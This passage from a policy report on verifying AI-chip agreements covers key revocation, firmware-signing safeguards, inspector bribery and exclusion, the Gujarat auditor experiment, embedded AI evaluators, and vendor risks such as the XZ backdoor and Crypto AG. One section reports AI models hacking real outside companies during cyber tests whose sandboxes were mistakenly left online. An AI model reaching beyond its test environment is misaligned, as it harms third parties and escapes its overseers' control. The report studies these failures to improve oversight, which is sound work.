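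Even for certificates, a verifier needs up-to-date information. NVIDIA's revocation service returns a status of good, revoked or unknown, which in the published example remains valid for one day. An isolated data centre cannot contact the service, so somebody has to carry the statuses in, or the verifier has to rely on old ones and may miss a recent revocation. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the results also include the certificate's expiry date and any reason for revocation, so the parties could agree in advance how to treat each reason. Open alternatives are less developed on revocation. A draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, covers how to issue identity certificates to devices but excludes revocation.

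Revoking a key is more disruptive the more chips it has certified. Suppose a provisioning key has certified 100,000 genuine chips and a thief has used it to certify 1,000 false ones. Revoking it invalidates all 101,000 certificates. The verifier can readmit the genuine chips only if it has a reliable list of them. It can't rely on the dates on the certificates, because the thief can write any date. If the list comes from the factory where the key was stolen, inspectors may have to examine the chips themselves. A regime under political pressure might hesitate to revoke the key at all.

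A vendor, or a government that can give it orders, could also use revocation to coerce a rival, by revoking the certificates of the rival's honest chips so that compliant data centres look suspicious. The authority to revoke therefore needs its own safeguards. If a key theft is discovered months later, the verifier has to recheck every attestation made since the theft against whatever power readings, network records or inspection reports it has kept.

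### Safeguards inside the signing organisation

A vendor can separate the person who builds firmware from the person who signs it. The builder submits a finished file, and the signer checks that the required reviews and tests were done before authorising the signature. A disloyal developer then cannot release an unauthorised version alone, and a disloyal signer still needs a way to obtain an altered file. The separation gives less protection if the signer approves whatever the build system delivers. No signer can check a large firmware file by reading it, so an attacker who controls the build system may get an honest signer to sign an altered file.

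If the key is confined to a hardware security module (HSM), an intruder cannot steal a copy, as thieves did at NVIDIA and MSI. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that mistakes allowed its key to leave a secure signing environment, which an HSM is designed to prevent. An intruder inside the network may still be able to sign files with the HSM, but the device can record each signature, so investigators could list the files that need withdrawing. They could not compile that list if the key had been copied, because the thief can sign files without leaving a record at the company. A public log of signed software would let outsiders check what had been signed too.

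Short-lived subordinate keys limit how long a stolen key is useful. The root key stays offline and signs certificates for the subordinate keys, which handle daily signing and expire after a fixed period. Custodians rarely need the root key, so fewer people have regular access to it. This works well for attestation, where the verifier has a clock and can refuse an expired certificate. It is harder to do for firmware, because a chip may have no trustworthy clock when it starts and owners expect old firmware to keep working. Similarly, the expired NVIDIA certificates remained dangerous because Windows still accepted old signatures on drivers.

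Rollback protection is meant to stop a prover from reinstalling old firmware to exploit a serious flaw that the vendor has since fixed. The old firmware still has a valid signature, so checking signatures doesn't block it. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual defence, in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher one. This doesn't stop someone who holds the signing key, because they can give a malicious file any version number. If that file also raises the stored number far enough, the chip may reject the vendor's genuine repairs. Rollback protection can cause problems even when the signer is honest, because a chip that has accepted a faulty update may be unable to return to the version that worked.

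All of these measures leave the decision within one company, whereas a second signature lets the device's owner share it. In Caliptra, an open design for the security component of data-centre chips, the vendor signs the firmware and the owner can sign it too. If the chip is set to require both signatures, a thief with the vendor's key cannot install firmware on a customer's chips without that customer's approval. A cloud company can also test an update before signing it, so a bad update approved by the vendor no longer reaches every customer automatically.

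How much the second signature helps a verifier depends on who the owner is. A data-centre owner in one country and a chip vendor in a rival country have reasons to watch each other. If both are in the prover's country, their government may be able to obtain both signatures with one order. An owner who wants to cheat will also approve firmware that hides the cheating, in which case the second signature gives the verifier no more protection than the vendor's alone.

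Petrie and Aarne propose a more general rule, under which hardware accepts an update only if enough of a list of named stakeholders have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and the verifier could be on the list. They add that an update might change the rules for accepting later updates. This would help when a party leaves the agreement or loses its key, but it could also be used to remove a party that objects. If two signatories could replace a rule that required three signatures, the third would have no real veto, so changing the rule would need at least as many signatures as the rule itself. Any party whose signature is required could also delay an urgent repair by refusing to sign or by losing its key.

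## How do inspectors fail, and what keeps them honest?

Firmware signers and key custodians work at a distance from the chips, so inspectors still have to visit the data centre. Disloyal inspectors could defeat all three technical layers by themselves. The closest evidence on how they might behave comes from weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran, and from a field experiment on pollution auditors in India.

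### Bribery

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, told Reuters in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's deputy, Tariq Aziz, had tried to buy a favourable report. Ekéus said that "a couple of million was there if we report right," according to a British newspaper account quoted in the Outside the Beltway blog post *Saddam Tried to Bribe WMD Inspectors*. He said he refused. According to Fox News, he also said that the regime had made such offers to other UN officials.

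Aziz denied it, at least in part. The Independent's *Tariq Aziz denies offering Chirac oil vouchers as bribes before invasion* quotes notes he wrote in detention near Baghdad. Investigators had asked whether he recommended giving money or oil to several people, including Ekéus, and he wrote that he had said no. That leaves Ekéus's word against Aziz's about a conversation that took place at least eight years before Ekéus described it publicly.

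Other inspectors in Iraq worked for the UN's oil-for-food programme, which let the country sell oil under supervision to pay for food and medicine. *Senate Investigators Say Iraq Bribed Inspector in U.N. Program* (Miller, 2005) reported an allegation that one UN inspector took Iraqi money. A separate inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found that political reasons had overridden UN rules in the award of contracts to two inspection companies, Saybolt and Lloyd's Register Inspection (Los Angeles Times, *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program*). Even without a bribe, a contractor chosen for political reasons has a reason to please whoever arranged the choice.

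If a prover bribes the head of an inspectorate, the head can change the conclusion that honest inspectors reached, but those inspectors will know. Bribing a field inspector is probably cheaper and leaves fewer witnesses, but he can change only what he reports from one site. If he went alone, his superiors have no other account of what he saw.

Like the cases of stolen keys, these cases are weak evidence of how often insiders are disloyal, because both parties to a successful bribe have reason to keep quiet.

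### Use by a government

The Iraq commission depended on governments, above all the United States, for staff, aircraft and intelligence. Charles Duelfer, the commission's deputy chairman, describes how he got the job in 1993 in an interview in the United Nations digital library. Robert Gallucci, a senior State Department official, had been the first deputy chairman. Duelfer's name went to Ekéus with a couple of others, and Ekéus interviewed him and picked him. There was nothing improper in this, but a government that supplies the candidates has some influence over an inspectorate even when it does not make the final choice.

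In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications for its own purposes. The inspectors had a legitimate reason to intercept some of this traffic, since they wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The controversy was over who controlled the recordings and what else the US did with them. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying. The inspectors had left the country in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and a year later the UN replaced the commission with a new body.

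An inspector who also collects intelligence for a government may still report every violation honestly, but the spying gives the prover a good reason to keep inspectors out and makes its refusal harder for other states to condemn. The danger is greater with AI because a rival could use much of what an inspector might see in a leading data centre, such as the hardware design or the code of an unreleased model. The prover's government would assume, perhaps correctly, that some inspectors report to an intelligence service.

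A government that wants to leave an agreement could also press its nationals in the inspectorate to report a violation that did not happen. A prover therefore needs protection from false accusations as well as from theft.

### Exclusion of the competent

A state can weaken an inspectorate by rejecting its most knowledgeable inspectors, without corrupting anyone. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposes individual inspectors, and the state may object to any of them, either when they are proposed or after they have started work. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, its director general can refer the matter to the agency's board. States have this right for a sensible reason, because they may have grounds to think that a particular inspector is a spy, as the Iraqi case shows.

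Iran used its right to reject inspectors in September 2023. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), Grossi said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country. They were specialists in uranium enrichment, which can produce material for a bomb, and had worked at Iran's enrichment plants. Grossi condemned the step as "disproportionate and unprecedented", but conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted it. Iran did not claim that the inspectors had done anything wrong. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported that the foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The inspectors were still barred in November, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow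 to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

Inspections continued with less experienced people. Selective exclusion is hard to respond to because the visits still take place, the reports still arrive, and nobody can point to a violation that an excluded expert would have noticed.

Since then Iran has shut the agency out of its most important sites altogether, for different reasons. Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that inspectors had not entered the bombed facilities since the first strikes, and that in the latest quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran has not told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France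 and Germany said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors away. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions are met. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says the agency has asked for "incremental steps" towards a return.

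The four governments complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. Inspectors normally build on an unbroken record of earlier counts, seals and camera recordings. If the record has a gap, they have to re-establish what exists and where it is. A gap of a few weeks could cause the same problem in an AI data centre. The prover could move chips out or change the cabling during that time, so returning inspectors would have to recount and re-examine everything.

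Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a violation itself. This works better when a party denies inspectors access to a site than when it objects to individual inspectors, which a treaty has to allow in some form. An AI agreement could limit the damage from such objections by giving each side a fixed number and requiring it to use them before an inspector starts work. It could also require the prover to accept a replacement with the same specialism.

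### Deception and too few inspectors

An honest and experienced inspector who is allowed into the site may still count server cases that contain no AI chips. A rack of cases looks much the same with or without the chips, so a prover that has moved its chips to a hidden site could leave dummies behind. Officers who check on exported chips in a buyer's country can be fooled in the same way. The defence is to open or test some of the machines. If 5% of the cases in a hall are dummies, an inspector who opens 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% are dummies, the inspector has to open about 600 for the same chance. The inspector has to choose which cases to open, because the host would pick ones that contain chips.

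A small team with one day on site has a lot of work to do. An understaffed inspectorate will open fewer cases, visit fewer sites, and leave longer gaps between visits. It may also accept the host's paperwork instead of taking its own measurements. All of this can happen in good faith, and the resulting report can look exactly like one from a thorough inspection.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what makes inspectors tell the truth comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. A team of auditors visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

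*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. The old system's rules already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

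The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers assigned 233 plants at random to the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
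- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old arrangement, which gave the researchers a close estimate of the true figure for both groups.

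| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for dust, while back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the remaining gap in the dust readings shows that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

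Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit but often threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a reading was more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured fall, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

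The most useful result for verification comes from audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid it than where the plant had, so the difference cannot be due to good auditors replacing bad ones. These were ordinary firms that lied much less when their income did not depend on it, and a background check would probably not have screened them out.

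Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Plants could undermine a higher fee with side payments if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. Reported pollution jumped in the treated plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus has an effect by itself. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may be too short a trial, since the back-checkers could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

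### What carries over to inspectors of states

The lesson that applies most directly to AI verification is that a prover should not choose its inspectors or be able to end their income. The IAEA largely meets this condition, because member states fund a common budget and the agency assigns the staff. States can still influence inspectors through their careers. An inspector on loan from a national ministry may expect to return there, and one who offends an important state may lose the next posting.

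Back-checks only partly carry over to AI verification. They worked in Gujarat because a factory's chimney gives similar readings two weeks later. A second team can recount chips or re-examine seals, but it cannot observe a training run that ended before it arrived. For such a run, the second measurement has to come from a stored record that the first team could not alter, such as power readings or network hashes.

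Random back-checks also deter repeated lying better than a single lie. If a second team repeats 20% of inspections and exposes every false report it checks, an inspector who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Gujarat's auditors depended on steady business from many plants, but a state hiding one large training run may need only one false report and can pay far more for it than a textile factory could. The back-check rate should therefore be much higher for the sites with the most chips.

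The largest difference is that the factories' regulator could turn off their electricity, while a treaty has no such authority over a major state. If the parties do nothing about an accurate report, the prover has little reason to comply, and the inspectors have little reason to take risks for the next report.

### Rotation, surprise and mixed teams

Rotation limits how long an inspector and a host have to build a relationship. It is weak by itself, as Gujarat's three-year limit shows, because the next auditor had the same reasons to lie. Rotation also removes inspectors who have visited a site for years and so notice a new cable or a changed routine. Iran's choice of whom to exclude suggests how valuable that experience is. One compromise is to rotate most of a team while one member stays longer.

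Verifiers can withhold both the date of a visit and the names of the inspectors. If the prover doesn't know the date, it has no time to hide things. Gujarat's ordinary audits took place on agreed dates, so plants could run their filters on the day of the audit. If the prover doesn't know which inspectors will come, it doesn't know whom to bribe, though it will still know the pool of possible names if it has the right to object to them.

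Shrinking that pool makes a fully corrupt team much more likely. Suppose an agency has 30 qualified inspectors and sends teams of three, drawn at random. The prover has secretly recruited three of the 30, and one honest team member is enough to expose a false report. The chance that all three recruits are drawn together is 1 in 4,060. If the prover can veto 20 honest inspectors, only ten remain, and the chance rises to 1 in 120. Over a hundred visits, the chance of at least one fully corrupt team rises from about 2% to 57%. A prover that learns the names early can wait for a visit by such a team before it moves anything. A shortage of qualified people has the same effect as the vetoes.

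Mixed-nationality teams make it harder for one government to direct a whole visit. A colleague from a rival country will notice private meetings with the host, and may refuse to sign a report that leaves something out. The members should also have different employers at home. But if every member must agree on the findings, one can block an accurate accusation, so a dissenting member should be able to report separately.

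Escorts can protect the prover by stopping inspectors from opening the wrong cabinet or leaving a device behind, and by contradicting false claims about what the inspectors found. But escorts also give the prover hours of contact with people it may want to recruit, and they can steer a tired team towards the parts of the building the prover wants it to see. Keeping at least two inspectors with the escorts at all times prevents private conversations between an inspector and an escort, but it uses up scarce inspection staff.

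### Neighbours inspecting each other

Argentina and Brazil went further and made use of national loyalty. Each had a nuclear programme that the other did not fully trust. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, to account for nuclear material in both countries. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Many are specialists who work for nuclear organisations at home and join the agency for particular missions.

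Under this arrangement, inspectors usually serve their own country's interests by doing their job well. A Brazilian who overlooked hidden material in Argentina would be harming Brazil. The host would have to turn the inspector against his own country, which is a bigger step than persuading a neutral official to be lenient. The inspectors also know the technology because they work with similar equipment.

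Inspectors from a rival country have a motive to steal secrets or exaggerate what they find, so the host needs escorts and a way to contest findings. Two governments that inspect each other could also agree to overlook each other's violations and deceive everyone else. In Brazil and Argentina, the IAEA guards against this by inspecting both countries too, under an agreement with them and their joint nuclear inspection agency, ABACC.

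The United States and China could adopt the same principle for AI data centres, but it would be harder for them. Argentina and Brazil were already reconciling when they founded ABACC, and the inspectors were looking for material that both sides could weigh and measure. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre, or Chinese inspectors in an American one, would be close to some of the host's most valuable secrets. Either government is unlikely to accept reciprocal inspection without technical limits on what inspectors can take away, such as the isolated computers that Cankaya proposes.

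### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outsiders, voluntarily rather than under a treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, under which the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. The accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model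 is safe* (2026).

Anthropic was the first to act, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives some of the terms. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, but not to users' data, legal material or details of model architecture. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic cannot forbid publication, though it can require METR to black out a few categories of information defined beforehand. This limit on Anthropic's control matters because a company that had to approve the whole report could prevent its release.

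OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

In all these cases the company chooses its evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies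 they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A business partner on a direct contract seems to fall short of the spirit of that rule, even if the contract is a small part of Accenture's income.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The claim about closeness draws on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties do not show that METR has softened a finding, but friendship can influence judgement without any payment, so a central pool of money would not remove that influence.

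Embedded evaluators also learn less when employees avoid talking to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed men wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

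The pool of qualified organisations is small. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, enough to assign them at random. With so few AI evaluators, random assignment changes little, and whoever repeats a measurement will often know the people who made the first one. METR is on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's, so if its methods miss something at one company, they may well miss it at the other.

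More organisations would help only if they could evaluate AI systems reliably. Researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how AI systems behave outside the test setting, and that evaluation becomes less accurate as systems become more complex. A factory auditor could compare one reading with a second reading of the same chimney. Until AI evaluators can expect the same result when they repeat one another's measurements, a back-check that disagrees will not show whether the first evaluator was dishonest, mistaken or using a different test.

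## Can a regime avoid depending on the vendor's own engineers?

Inspectors and outside evaluators examine equipment that other people designed, and most of those people work for the vendor. A regime that monitors today's AI chips cannot do without the vendor's engineers. It can reduce how much it relies on their word, but a remedy that works against one disloyal engineer may do little against a vendor that answers to a state.

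Much of what the vendor's engineers know is not public. Gu and colleagues had to use patents and experiments to work out how NVIDIA's H100 starts up, and an inspector who gets an odd reading from such a chip will probably have to ask the vendor whether it is normal. The same engineers write the firmware. Petrie and Aarne expect anyone who wants to change it to need substantial help from the chip's designers, because the designs are secret and secure boot rejects unsigned code.

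Even independent monitoring equipment may need the vendor's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a third party's device into a spare slot in the server, where it could read the AI chip's memory. NVIDIA generally supports this kind of access, but the mode that protects data from the machine's operator currently blocks it. Someone, most likely NVIDIA, may have to change that mode before the device can work.

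Vendors also repair the devices and often supply the tools for inspecting them. An inspector who uses the vendor's program to read a chip's firmware version sees only what the program displays. People who approve cryptocurrency transfers depend on their wallet's interface in the same way, and a tampered interface has already misled some of them.

### A contributor who planted a backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful corrections. The next year several little-known accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin, who had written that he was struggling with his mental health, gave Jia Tan a growing role, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

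In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of the XZ library that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands without logging in. Jia Tan had hidden the hostile code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it.

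Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the bad versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux and few of the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person.

A chip vendor would check a new employee's identity and would normally have more than one person review code. But perhaps only two or three people understand a given piece of firmware well, and they may not look closely at the code of a colleague who has done good work on it for years. Freund could also trace the delay into the source code himself. An inspector of AI chips with secret firmware would have to report such a delay to the vendor, and the report might go to the vendor's equivalent of Jia Tan.

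### A vendor that two intelligence services owned

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had the machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the ownership in 2020, using an internal CIA history.

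Most of the staff did not know who owned the company. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, suspected that it was working with German intelligence. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently repaired the weaknesses there without permission. American codebreakers could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and in 1977 the chief executive dismissed Frutiger.

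Crypto AG customers who became suspicious had to rely on the company's own experts. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had leaked secrets. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who was secretly working with US intelligence. He told the Argentines that the leak had probably come from an old voice scrambler and that their main cipher machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG.

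Background checks, separate signers and two-person rules inside Crypto AG would not have protected its customers, because management had approved the weakness. The company saw the employee who fixed the machines as disloyal. A government that can give a vendor secret orders can get the same result without owning it. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments.

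The Soviet Union and China were not exposed to Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines because they never bought any. A verifier has less freedom to refuse a suspect product, because the chips it has to check are already in the prover's data centres and may come from a supplier in the prover's own country.

### A mistake that four AI developers shared

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that its models had reached outside companies' systems during tests run with Irregular.

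The companies' statements agree about the main error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the test machines had live internet access when they should have had none. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and said that neither company knew about it until late July. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the tests were meant to be isolated and that a misconfiguration had left them connected. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google's confirmation came last, on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had worked with its testing partner, which the Wall Street Journal identified as Irregular, to adjust the procedures.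 Irregular said that internet access had been unintended in Google's test too, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

A second error made the first one worse. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a target company whose name matched a real web domain, and that their background check missed the match. Irregular traces all the disclosures to this one test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved the name. Choosing a new name would fix only that scenario, and an open connection could still affect any other test on the same machines.

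The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a separate breach. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had got into real systems. A review of a random 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much easier, and Anthropic concedes that careful checks of every access path beforehand would have helped. Its first review also missed a set of transcripts, in which it later reported a fourth incident, from January.

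The customers could not tell from outside how far the mistake had spread. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the mistake had affected other clients. Google confirmed its incidents six weeks later, although it had detected them in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but it published before Google had commented. The computer scientist Alan Woodward complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

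None of the statements suggests that anyone at Irregular acted in bad faith. The company says customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to recheck a set-up. A verification regime could easily repeat the mistake. If one contractor installed the isolated computers that verifiers use to examine confidential AI work, a connection left open by habit could expose the secrets of every country that used them.

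### Open designs and random teardown

The six remedies below each replace trust in the vendor with trust in somebody else.

| Remedy | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually vetted open designs | The vendor's account of what a device does | The few people able to review the design, and the factory |
| Random teardown | The factory's assurance that the chips match the design | The few people able to read a chip layout |
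| Reproducible builds | The staff and machines that compile the firmware | The authors and reviewers of the source code |
| Public release logs | The vendor's assurance that every customer gets the same firmware | Whoever watches the log and judges each release |
| Second suppliers | The loyalty and competence of a single firm | Parts, tools and habits that the suppliers share |
| Supervised repair | The honesty of an engineer working unobserved | The supervisor's understanding of the work |

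With an open design, engineers from both sides can read the plans of a device before anyone builds it. Baker and colleagues call for open, highly vetted designs for secure boot, tamper-proofing and protecting data in use. Somebody still has to develop them, and the makers of leading chips would then have to adopt them. Petrie and Aarne propose a compromise in which a chip maker publishes the block of circuits that does the checking and keeps the rest secret.

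Even the compromise would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such circuits to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and that older chips might remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacing an existing part, such as the network card, with an auditable one would be faster and need less help from the chip's designers, but an attacker may find an added part easier to disconnect.

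Publishing a design does not ensure that anyone competent reads it. Anyone could read the XZ Utils code, but one tired volunteer maintained it. An AI agreement would have to pay reviewers on both sides and give them time. Publication could help a lot against a vendor like Crypto AG, because outside mathematicians could have studied its ciphers without relying on the company's experts.

Open plans do not prove that the factory followed them, so inspectors would send a random sample of chips to a laboratory for teardown. They have to choose the sample after the chips have left the factory, or the supplier could set aside clean ones. If the factory altered every chip, testing one may be enough. If it altered only 0.5% of them, destroying 100 chips gives a 39% chance of catching an altered one. When a vendor builds the weakness into the design, as Crypto AG did, every chip will match its plans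 and pass.

Somebody also has to recognise an alteration among billions of tiny structures. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned layout with the code that describes the design is an unsolved research problem. Until it is solved, the result depends on a small group of specialists, some of whom have probably worked for chip makers or hope to. The parties could use two laboratories in different countries and secretly include a few chips with known alterations among the samples. If a laboratory missed half of these, the verifier would have little reason to trust its reports that other chips are unaltered.

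Under Cankaya's proposal, each side treats any processor made outside its own country as untrusted, even after tearing it down for inspection. The verifier therefore does not need anyone to certify a rival's chip, but it does depend on its own vendor's engineers. A country without a chip industry would have to trust another country's vendor.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

Engineers write firmware as readable source code, and a compiler turns it into the file the chip runs. Somebody who controls the vendor's build machines can add hostile code during compilation without changing the source. Reproducible builds defend against this. The vendor publishes the exact source, compiler version and settings, and removes anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. Independent parties then compile the source and compare hashes of their results. If the vendor's file differs from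 everyone else's, the parties refuse to install it until somebody explains why.

The parties first have to agree to build from source that reviewers have actually read, rather than from a package that a maintainer has prepared for them. In the XZ Utils case, if all of them had compiled Jia Tan's release archive on the same kind of system, they would have got identical files containing the same backdoor, and the comparison would have raised no alarm. The public repository lacked the script that activated the backdoor, so comparing a build from the repository with one from the archive could have exposed it.

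Identical results also prove little if all the builders use one corrupt compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's. Using compilers of separate origin makes such an attack harder. A more ordinary obstacle is that chip vendors keep firmware source code secret. They might let both sides' reviewers read and compile it in a guarded room, but then the reviewers would be a small, known group that an intelligence service could try to recruit.

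A vendor could also deceive one customer by signing a special version of the firmware for it. Crypto AG sold stronger machines to some governments than to others, and no customer could easily find out. A public append-only log addresses this problem. The log's operator adds an entry for every signed release and hashes it together with the earlier entries, so anyone who has kept an old hash can tell if the operator later alters or deletes one of those entries. Data centres would install only firmware that appears in the log. The parties would also compare their latest hashes, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show each of them a different log.

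Logging a release does not show that it is safe. Jia Tan's versions were public from the first day, and a thief with a vendor's stolen signing key could log a malicious file too. The log's value depends on someone examining the file before it reaches the chips. A compulsory two-week wait would give reviewers time, but it would also delay fixes for known flaws. The parties would therefore need a faster route for urgent repairs, which an attacker would naturally try to use.

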